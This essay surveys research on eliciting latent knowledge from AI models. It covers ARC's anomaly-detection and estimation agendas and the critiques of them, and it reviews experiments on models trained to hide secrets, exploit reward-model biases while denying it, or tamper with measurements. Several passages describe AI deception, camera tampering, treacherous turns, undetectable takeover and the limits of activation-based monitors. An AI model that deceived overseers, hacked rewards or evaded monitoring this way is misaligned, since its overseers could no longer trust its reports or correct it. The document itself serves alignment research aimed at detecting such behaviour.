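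He argued that ARC could deal with alien concepts by updating an honest reporter at each training step, so it would not need to decode them in a finished model. Each step changes the model slightly, and ARC's task is to find an honest reporter for the new model, given one for the previous model. If this is possible at every step, and people can find an honest reporter for the simple model at the start, ARC will have an honest reporter throughout training. Small errors could still build up over a long run, and the argument does not cover learning that happens between steps.

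Christiano asked Soares to describe a specific computation that would make the reporter fail. He anticipated the reply that the dangerous cases are exactly those no human understands, and said that ARC could construct stand-ins for them. It could take a fact about reasoning that people understand, imagine that no one had discovered it, and ask whether the reporter would still work.

Another commenter offered the kind of example Christiano wanted. A language model whose weights no longer change could gradually become more capable by keeping notes and using them to record and test hypotheses. It might write the notes in its own cipher. The model would have to read the notes to use them, so a reporter could observe that part of its computation, but the reporter might never have been trained on anything similar. This example makes Soares's first objection much more concrete, though it does not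 show that a reporter would fail.

John Wentworth thought Christiano was asking for the wrong thing. If the hard part of alignment is finding a faithful concrete version of the problem, he argued, then a method that starts from concrete versions assumes that part is already done. Researchers often see similar-looking obstacles in many different plans before they can define what the obstacles have in common. Wentworth compared ignoring that evidence to saying that nobody has any idea whether an updated Covid vaccine works until a full clinical trial is complete. He also thought ARC's method would produce strategies that ignore unknown dangers.

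Christiano replied that he wanted concrete examples of particular plans failing for the reason in question, and that these need not be formalised. He said he knew of none for the sharp left turn, because existing plans already fail in more basic ways. He compared his critics to someone who tells a cryptographer not to bother with a known attack on secure messages, because the real difficulty is that security is hard. A commenter extended the analogy to include an engineer building a quantum computer, which the cryptographer's model of an attacker might omit.

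Christiano's rule is sensible for deciding what to work on, since nobody can fix a failure they can't describe. Wentworth's objection matters more if ARC ever claims success. In practice, ARC's "worst case" is the worst one anybody has described, so a proposal that survives every counterexample researchers have imagined may still fail in a case they haven't.

Soares returned to Greenblatt's plan in September 2022 and set out its assumptions, including that something roughly like gradient descent would drive most capability gains. Greenblatt hoped the plan would extend to other sources of capability, but Soares said he had not understood how.

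### The normal reason

By November 2022, ARC was working on a way to solve ELK without translating the predictor's concepts. The method, mechanistic anomaly detection, checks whether a model has produced an output for the usual reason.

Suppose the owner has a set of cases in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault. The predictor's forecasts for these cases follow a very specific pattern. Several cameras show the same object from different angles, and the object hardly changes between frames. ARC wanted an explanation of how the predictor's weights produce this pattern. For a predictor that simulates physics, the explanation might be that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms.

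The owner then considers a new plan, and the predictor again forecasts footage of a diamond. If a robber would swap the diamond for a fake between two frames, the footage looks the same, but the old explanation no longer accounts for it. The frames match because the robber studied the diamond and made a fake that reflects light the same way. If the robber would hijack the camera instead, the old explanation fails because the camera no longer captures light from the vault. An anomaly detector should flag the plan in either case, even though nobody has found which part of the predictor represents "diamond".

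ARC thought this should work even against a replica accurate to the position of each atom. Atoms in a diamond normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but this does not explain why they are in the right places after somebody has replaced them all. By the same reasoning, a detector would presumably flag Charlie Steiner's atom-by-atom replacement, and nobody would have to decide whether the result is the same diamond.

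Let f(x) measure some property of the model's output on input x, such as whether it predicts a safe-looking diamond, and let E[f] be the average of f over the trusted cases. For a new input x\*, the detector measures how much of the difference f(x\*) − E[f] comes from the mechanisms that explain f's variation across the trusted cases. An unusual input can pass this test if the model handles it normally, and an ordinary-looking input can fail.

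ARC illustrated this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. A pattern called a glider moves diagonally across the grid. One sensor is at position (25, 25) and another at (75, 75), and in every trusted case, a glider that triggers the first sensor triggers the second 200 steps later. But two separate gliders could produce the same readings if they arrived at the right times. The detector has to distinguish these cases by how the predictor computes its forecast.

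All of this depends on a definition of "explanation" that ARC did not yet have. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the remaining work into defining explanations, finding them for important behaviours, and checking whether an explanation accounts for a particular output. ARC expected progress on the definition and the check, but it had no simple reason to believe that finding explanations was feasible, and considered this the main technical risk.

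### Criticism from a former researcher

David Matolcsi worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of its plan. In April and May 2025 he published three posts about the obstacles, which ARC recommended on its blog. He put the ambitious version's chance of success at about zero, and said that his former colleagues usually put it at 10–20%. In *David Matolcsi's Shortform*, he recalled that outsiders often took only minutes to reach questions he could not answer, such as what it means for an argument to explain a behaviour.

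His greatest worry was about facts that have no explanation inside the network. A language model completes "Barack" with "Obama" because the words appeared together in its training data, and the full reasons are in American political history. ARC would have to accept some facts like this without further explanation. But if it accepted "the model behaves well when asked to" in the same way, it would learn nothing about whether the model was only pretending.

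ARC's answer at the time was to give the explanation-finding process a limited computing budget and have it explain the most important things first. Matolcsi did not see how the process would identify those things. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that the two are connected. Gravity would explain both facts, so a process that rewarded good explanations might spend its budget rediscovering Newton's physics and never get to the deception.

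Explanations that appeal to goals cause a similar problem. People explain why a shop has food by saying that competent employees are paid to stock the shelves, and any short explanation of a world full of agents will include steps like this. But one could also explain the vault footage by saying that a competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond, and that explanation is just as good when the AI has tampered with the cameras.

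Matolcsi doubted that anyone could use anomaly detection to separate tampering from harmless novelty. For example, a robber might send a swarm of nanobots, and the vault's AI might build its own swarm and save the diamond. Because no trusted case involved nanobots, a detector might wrongly flag this defence as tampering. ARC agreed that it needed a way to deal with false alarms, although Matolcsi's colleagues expected them to be rarer than he did.

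ARC proposed checking for tampering by removing half of the AI's actions, since half-finished tampering tends to look inconsistent. If the AI honestly protects the diamond, removing half of its actions may let the diamond be stolen, but the cameras will agree about it. If the AI has faked the footage, one camera may show a diamond and another an empty pedestal. Matolcsi thought this was clever, but he found cases where it fails. An AI might delegate the tampering to another AI, which leaves no obvious half-finished version. Or a robber might attack the cameras, and then removing half of an honest AI's defences would also make the cameras disagree. ARC had no solution to the second case.

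He also questioned whether the method would catch an AI that behaves well in training and betrays its developers later. If such an AI always does whatever will gain it power in the long run, it may betray them for the same reason it behaved well.

An ARC researcher replied in the comments that the best case for the work was more limited than the plan Matolcsi had criticised. The researcher argued that a formal theory of explanation that applied convincingly to neural networks would probably be useful for something, even if the details of anomaly detection changed. Matolcsi answered that even this theory would have to deal with brute facts from the training data. After thinking further, the researcher agreed that no realistic alignment application could avoid dealing with them, and said it seemed worth working on both problems in parallel.

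Christiano gave a fuller answer in 2026. ARC had once expected to treat some logical facts, such as the value of a queen in chess, as brute facts, and he agreed that this had been worrying. ARC now aimed to explain everything in a purely computational system and to accept brute facts only about data from the outside world, such as the simple fact that the word "Obama" follows "Barack". By contrast, the claim that a model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so a process that prefers simple facts should not adopt it as a starting point.

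Christiano also said that ARC no longer needed to decide what to explain first. It wanted one explanation, π, roughly as large as the network and learned during training. An estimator G_m(X | π) would use π to estimate any quantity X of interest, becoming more accurate as its computing budget m increased. This position is clearer and easier to prove wrong than the one Matolcsi criticised. But it requires ARC to explain all the structure a network has learned, and Christiano acknowledged that the changes made the plan look much more ambitious. Matolcsi thanked him and said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond in detail.

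### Estimation without sampling

ARC's 2026 agenda concerns how often a model would do something catastrophic, which developers would normally estimate by running the model many times. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by the researcher Mike Winer, describes the intended process. Without needing to have seen a catastrophic output, developers would record the structure that training adds to the network, use it to estimate the chance of catastrophe from the weights, and then train the model to lower that estimate.

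The central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any network architecture and level of precision, some "mechanistic" method can estimate a property of the network's behaviour at least as well as random sampling does, on average over networks with random weights. ARC has no exact definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is that such a method must never rely on the assumption that unexamined behaviour resembles behaviour already examined.

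Winer illustrates the rule with prime factors. Let λ(i) be +1 if the number i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and suppose we want the average of λ over all numbers up to 2^30. We check m = 1,000 of them, and their values add up to 40. Sampling divides 40 by m and gives 0.04, which assumes that the other billion or so numbers resemble the ones we checked. The mechanistic method assumes that λ averages zero and that its value at one number is no evidence about its value at another, so it divides 40 by 2^30 and gives about 0.00000004. Either assumption could be wrong, but ARC is betting that in that case there would be further structure to find that would correct the estimate.

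A network that answers honestly during training and dishonestly later is dangerous because its behaviour in training is a poor guide to its later behaviour. ARC does not expect people to understand the explanations that would expose such a network. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) allows these explanations to be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, provided that an algorithm can use them.

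Anomaly detection is optional in this agenda. Winer writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that he could not begin to explain how it would work. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic about it, but work on it is mostly on hold. However, *MAD Agenda*, an undated page by a researcher outside ARC, proposes some conjectures whose proof or refutation would count as progress.

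ARC's agenda still includes the obfuscation problem. If training could scramble a network as thoroughly as cryptographers think possible, no analysis of the finished weights would reveal how it works. ARC proposes to track the structure as it forms during training, before it can be hidden. Winer admits that ARC does not fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to identify structure and use it in an estimate, and says continued failure to find one would be a serious warning sign.

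The evidence so far comes from simpler networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports estimates that significantly outperform sampling on wide networks of a basic type with random weights. ARC has also launched a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve these estimates. The results support the conjecture about random networks but do not test the harder step, because untrained networks have none of the learned structure that could conceal deception.

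Later in 2026, Christiano returned to ARC as executive director. *Returning to ARC* (2026) presents the work as a backup in case existing alignment methods fail, and says it depends on two hypotheses. Christiano thinks the first, that everything a computation does has a good explanation, is very likely true. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He estimates about a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI arrives, and says that if the plan fails, there is a good chance ARC will know within 6–12 months. In the comments, he added that ARC could not yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks.

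In another reply there, Christiano described a part of ELK that a working estimator would leave unsolved. The estimator could estimate the probability that something would look terribly wrong if people investigated an incident, and that probability should rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over. But this would miss a takeover that no investigation could detect. To cover that case, Christiano wrote, ARC would have to find a way to refer to the causes of what people observe, not only to the observations. ARC had done little on this recently because he expected the main obstacle to be finding explanations at all.

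## What have experiments on language models shown?

While ARC worked on theory, other groups tested methods on language models. ELK's hard case is a question that no human can answer correctly, but experimenters need correct answers to score a method, so most have used questions they could answer themselves and withheld the answers from the method.

### Looking for truth without labels

One way to stop a reporter from copying human judgements is to train it without them. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The training uses no labels, only the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

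The researchers wrote two versions of each yes-or-no question, one answered "Yes" and one answered "No", and recorded the model's activations on both. Some of the difference between the two comes simply from the last word. To remove it, they subtracted the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and did the same for the "No" versions. The probe turns each result into a probability that the statement is true. If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" version and p⁻ the probability for the "No" version, the loss on one question is:

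L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 for everything, so the second term is small only if at least one of the probabilities is close to zero. Together, the terms train the probe to classify one version as true and the other as false, but they don't determine which. A probe that gets every answer backwards has the same loss, so Burns and colleagues scored each probe's answers both as given and reversed, and kept the higher accuracy.

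"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on six models and ten datasets, with tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for zero-shot prompting, which means asking the model directly without examples. These averages leave out one model that had already trained on most of the datasets. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%.

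In another experiment, more relevant to ELK, the researchers began each prompt with wrongly answered questions to encourage the model to keep answering wrongly. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS could therefore find answers that the model had available but did not give, although people already knew all of them.

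In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023), Fabien Roger found that one CCS probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well as probes trained on each dataset separately, so CCS does find something the datasets share. He was less sure that it finds what the model believes. Untrained probes with random weights averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets, partly because the rules let a probe reverse all its answers. Roger also ran CCS repeatedly, each time preventing the new probe from using any direction in the activations that an earlier probe had used. On most datasets, more than 20 such probes had similar accuracy.

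Burns replied under Roger's post that raising accuracy from 75% to 95% removes four-fifths of the errors, and that he had never claimed to find a uniquely good direction. He wanted to know whether the 20 probes sorted statements in roughly the same way, because then it would hardly matter which one people used. That is reasonable for film reviews but less reassuring for ELK, where two probes could agree on everything people can check and disagree about the rest.

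Google DeepMind's *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proved that the loss allows this. Let h(q) be any property of a question that is either 1 or 0, and suppose a probe outputs p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q). The two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always zero, so both terms of the loss are zero. This is true even if h only records something irrelevant to the right answer, such as whether the question mentions eggs. The argument is similar to c.trout's argument that labels alone don't determine what "diamond" refers to, but simpler. A real probe can use only properties that the activations represent simply enough, so the practical question is which of those it will find.

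DeepMind researchers added a sentence to each film review saying, at random, that Alice thinks the review is positive or negative. The unsupervised methods could then find Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The researchers concluded that these methods find whichever feature is most prominent. This fits Burns and colleagues' own earlier finding that the direction in which activations vary most is often a good truth detector.

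The DeepMind team expected more sophisticated methods to have similar trouble distinguishing a model's own knowledge from its simulation of what somebody else knows. That would be ARC's human simulator problem, arising in a method that uses no human labels. These experiments also used questions with known answers, but this matters less for a negative result, because a method that picks out Alice's opinion on film reviews instead of the truth has already failed an easier test than ELK.

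### Models trained to err

Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI lab, created a test in which a model's answers reliably differ from what it knows. For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), they built 12 datasets and trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained probes on prompts that the models answered truthfully and applied them to the prompts containing "Bob".

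The models' outputs separate true statements from false ones much better when the prompt doesn't mention Bob than when it does. The best probe recovered 89% of that gap, but less on questions harder than those in its training data. This is an encouraging sign that labels from easy cases can carry over to harder ones. But the researchers introduced the errors into a model that could already answer correctly, which may make the truth unusually easy to find.

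They also tried a form of ARC's mechanistic anomaly detection. Their detector could flag the untruthful behaviour when the model's internal activity differed from its activity on trusted prompts. The method is usable now because it didn't need the explanation of normal behaviour that ARC was looking for, but it doesn't resolve Matolcsi's worry about false alarms.

The experiment closest to ARC's vault example is a 2023 benchmark for detecting measurement tampering from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It has four text datasets, in which each example describes a situation and gives several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. When every measurement is positive, the task is to determine whether the outcome really occurred or something tampered with the measurements. Redwood's methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible performance.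 The benchmark reproduces the structure of ARC's problem well, but in situations simple enough for Redwood to know what happened.

### Models trained to keep a secret

By 2025, researchers were training models to conceal what they knew as well as to make mistakes. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) made three kinds of model that did this. One gives hints about a secret word without ever saying it. Another follows an encoded instruction in its prompt but won't reveal it. The third answers questions about health and lifestyle as though it knows the user's gender, but denies knowing it when asked.

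The researchers checked that each model could use its secret. They then had a smaller language model act as auditor, told it what kind of secret to look for and let it guess using various methods. It had one guess each for the secret word and the user's gender, and five for the encoded instruction.

In all three settings, the best methods were black-box methods, which control the text a model receives and read the text it produces. White-box methods, which examine the model's activations, also consistently helped the auditor but were less effective. This casts some doubt on the view that the way to find hidden knowledge is to examine a model's internals. But the secrets in these models could be expressed in a few words. Fine-tuning had taught the models not to disclose those words in ordinary conversation, but they could still write them.

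A human simulator would be harder to catch this way, because a method that stops a model from withholding an answer may only produce the same false answer. The secrets were also easier to recognise than a plan nobody can understand. The secret word can sometimes be guessed from the hints, and the original model could already decode some of the encoded instructions.

### A second personality

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, tried to make a model report its own misbehaviour. They added a small set of weights that they could switch on and off. The model first answered a user with these weights off. The researchers then switched them on to activate an "honest persona", which they asked to review the answer and mark it PASS or FAIL. The persona could draw on the model's internal state but could not influence the answer it reviewed.

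Training the persona raises the problem ARC originally described. If someone who saw only the answer could have written the training reviews, the persona might learn to imitate that person. Dietz and colleagues therefore gave their reviewer, Claude Sonnet 4.5, information that an outsider would lack. Claude wrote each task with two sets of instructions, one neutral and one meant to encourage misbehaviour, such as telling a model to avoid upsetting the author of an essay. It then compared the model's two answers and wrote the reviews the persona should learn to give.

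The main test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that Anthropic had designed for practising audits. This model has learned a list of invented biases in the system that scores its answers, such as a higher score for mentioning a country's population in parentheses. It exploits these biases but denies doing so. The honest persona flagged 96.6% of the answers that exploited them and passed 95.3% of those that did not, for an overall accuracy of 96.0%.

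Dietz and colleagues compared this with near-0% accuracy for the model before their training, but that figure is only the share of exploiting answers that the model reported. The same model scores 50% on the overall measure because it correctly passes every clean answer. An ordinary Llama model that only reads the answers scores 72.2%. The gain is still large, but some of the hacks could be detected from the answers alone.

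*Ablating Split Personality Training* (March 2026), by a member of the team, removes parts of the method to see which ones matter. Asking an ordinary follow-up question worked at least as well as invoking a second personality, and training converged two to three times faster. Leaving out the written review had no consistent effect on accuracy. Most importantly, a Llama model that had never learned the invented biases did about as well after the same training. Since it had no hidden knowledge of them, it must have succeeded by recognising suspicious features of the text. The 96% figure is therefore weak evidence that the method accesses hidden knowledge.

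The reviews themselves are better evidence. The exploiting model used the word "reward" in 10.8% of its reviews, compared with 0.5% for the clean model, which never wrote "reward model". The exploiting model also sometimes cited the fictional Oxford study behind its beliefs. Dietz reported that the team also activated the persona without any answer to review and asked about its trained habits. In one reply, it listed asking German speakers for tips and giving Chinese speakers excessive compliments. A reader could not have worked out that list from a single suspicious answer.

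The persona was very bad at detecting fabricated statistics unless its training included them. Dietz and colleagues suspected that a model can invent a number without representing it as false. If so, there may be no hidden knowledge to elicit, and even a perfect direct translator would not report the invention. The test also falls short of ELK's hard case, because the test's designers had planted the biases and knew which answers exploited them.

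### A Greek exercise

Some researchers now use "unsupervised elicitation" to mean getting a model to use its abilities on a task without showing it correct answers. *Unsupervised Elicitation* (2025), by Wen, Ankner and colleagues in an Anthropic-led team, reported that training without labels could compete with training on human labels in identifying common misconceptions, checking mathematics and judging helpfulness. A chat assistant trained this way also outperformed a similar one trained with human supervision. However, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), by Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, argued that the datasets behind such results differ from many real-world ones in ways that could make the methods look better than they are.

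In *my unsupervised elicitation challenge* (April 2026), Daniel Filan asked people who knew no Greek to get Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a fill-in-the-blank textbook exercise from his Ancient Greek homework. The model made mistakes that Filan could spot after a week of study. He later offered $100 and a textbook for the first correct answer.

The mistakes were in the accents, which change with the surrounding words. "Greek" is Ἑλληνικός and "word" is λόγος, but "Greek word" is Ἑλληνικὸς λόγος, with a different accent at the end of the first word. Filan had good reason to think the model knew the relevant rules. It got all the accents right when he translated the passage into English and had the model translate it back, and it could correct the exercise after several specific hints. The contestants could not use those hints because they did not know that accents were the problem.

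In *retrospective on my unsupervised elicitation challenge*, Filan counted a little over 20 entries, none of which succeeded with Opus 4.6. Most contestants told the model to check its work, or generated many answers and had it pick the best. Filan's impression was that these strategies did worse on average than giving the model the exercise with its reasoning mode on. Ryan Greenblatt spent about $100 on a system of several agents and also failed. Slightly over a week after the challenge began, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which solved the exercise on the first attempt once Filan turned on its reasoning mode.

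Filan guessed that the new model was better in general and perhaps split Greek text into more convenient pieces, but a commenter who compared the two models found that they split it in basically the same way. Nobody found a way to get the answer out of the old model without knowing what to look for.

This exercise is closer to ELK than most of the laboratory tests, because nobody planted the knowledge and the contestants could not check the answers. However, it is only one exercise, and Filan could grade the answer. Filan saw no sign of deception and described the failure as partly due to a lack of capability. More capable models may avoid many failures of this kind, but that is less reassuring for ELK, because they can also predict more accurately what their overseers will believe.

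### Describing a better judge

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, took a different approach to imperfect human feedback. They included a description of the answer's evaluator in each training example. When people later use the model, they describe a better evaluator than any in training and hope that the model will behave accordingly. In ARC's terms, the model would learn that its labels came from people with limited knowledge, and then answer for someone without those limits.

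In the first experiment, researchers trained a small Llama model on politically slanted answers with labels such as "strong progressive" or "moderate conservative". They then asked it for unbiased answers to paired questions from opposing political positions. Another model judged 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training on the same answers without labels. Random labels gave 49.4%, so the improvement came from the labels' meaning. The original model scored 82.0% before any of this training, so the method only partly offset the damage from the biased data.

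In the second experiment, a user proposed an answer to a one-digit sum, and the model had to judge whether it was correct. The researchers labelled each evaluator with a suggestibility score, which set the reward for agreeing with a wrong answer, and used scores between 0.5 and 1.5 in training. When they then told the model that its evaluator had a suggestibility of zero, it agreed with 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% when training had no labels. The model learned to respond strongly to the label in six of the nine training runs, but stayed sycophantic in the other three.

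The reward gives the model information that no evaluator in training could provide in ELK's hard case. Rejecting a wrong sum always earns 1, while accepting it earns s, so whenever s is below 1, honesty earns more and the model receives a direct signal about which sums are wrong. At s = 0.5, rejecting a wrong sum earns twice as much as accepting it. The experiment shows that a model can extend a trend from somewhat gullible judges to a strict one, but the gullible judges could have checked everything the strict one did.

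### Turning activations into text

Natural language autoencoders come closer to the reporter ARC had in mind. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from the description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction. This method closely resembles the largest family of winning entries in ARC's contest.

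ARC's objection about hidden messages applies here too, since reconstruction alone does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable. The researchers still found that the descriptions read as plausible interpretations and became more informative as training continued. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not mention this. Nobody had deliberately planted that belief. The team corroborated its findings with other methods, which is good evidence that the descriptions are sometimes right but also shows that people could not yet rely on them alone.

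Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from trying to fully understand networks towards work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their outputs may catch less. Anthropic now runs monitors on models in use that are based on tools for translating activations into text, but the team did not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

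A monitor can be useful long before it meets ARC's standard, particularly if investigators can follow up its warnings, but its honesty is harder to measure than its usefulness. In nearly all the experiments on language models, researchers planted the hidden knowledge or already had the true answers, because otherwise they could not have scored the results. A reporter that simulated a well-informed experimenter would pass these tests just as easily as one that reported what the model knew. Good results therefore do not show that a reporter would stay honest about something its experimenters had no way to find out.
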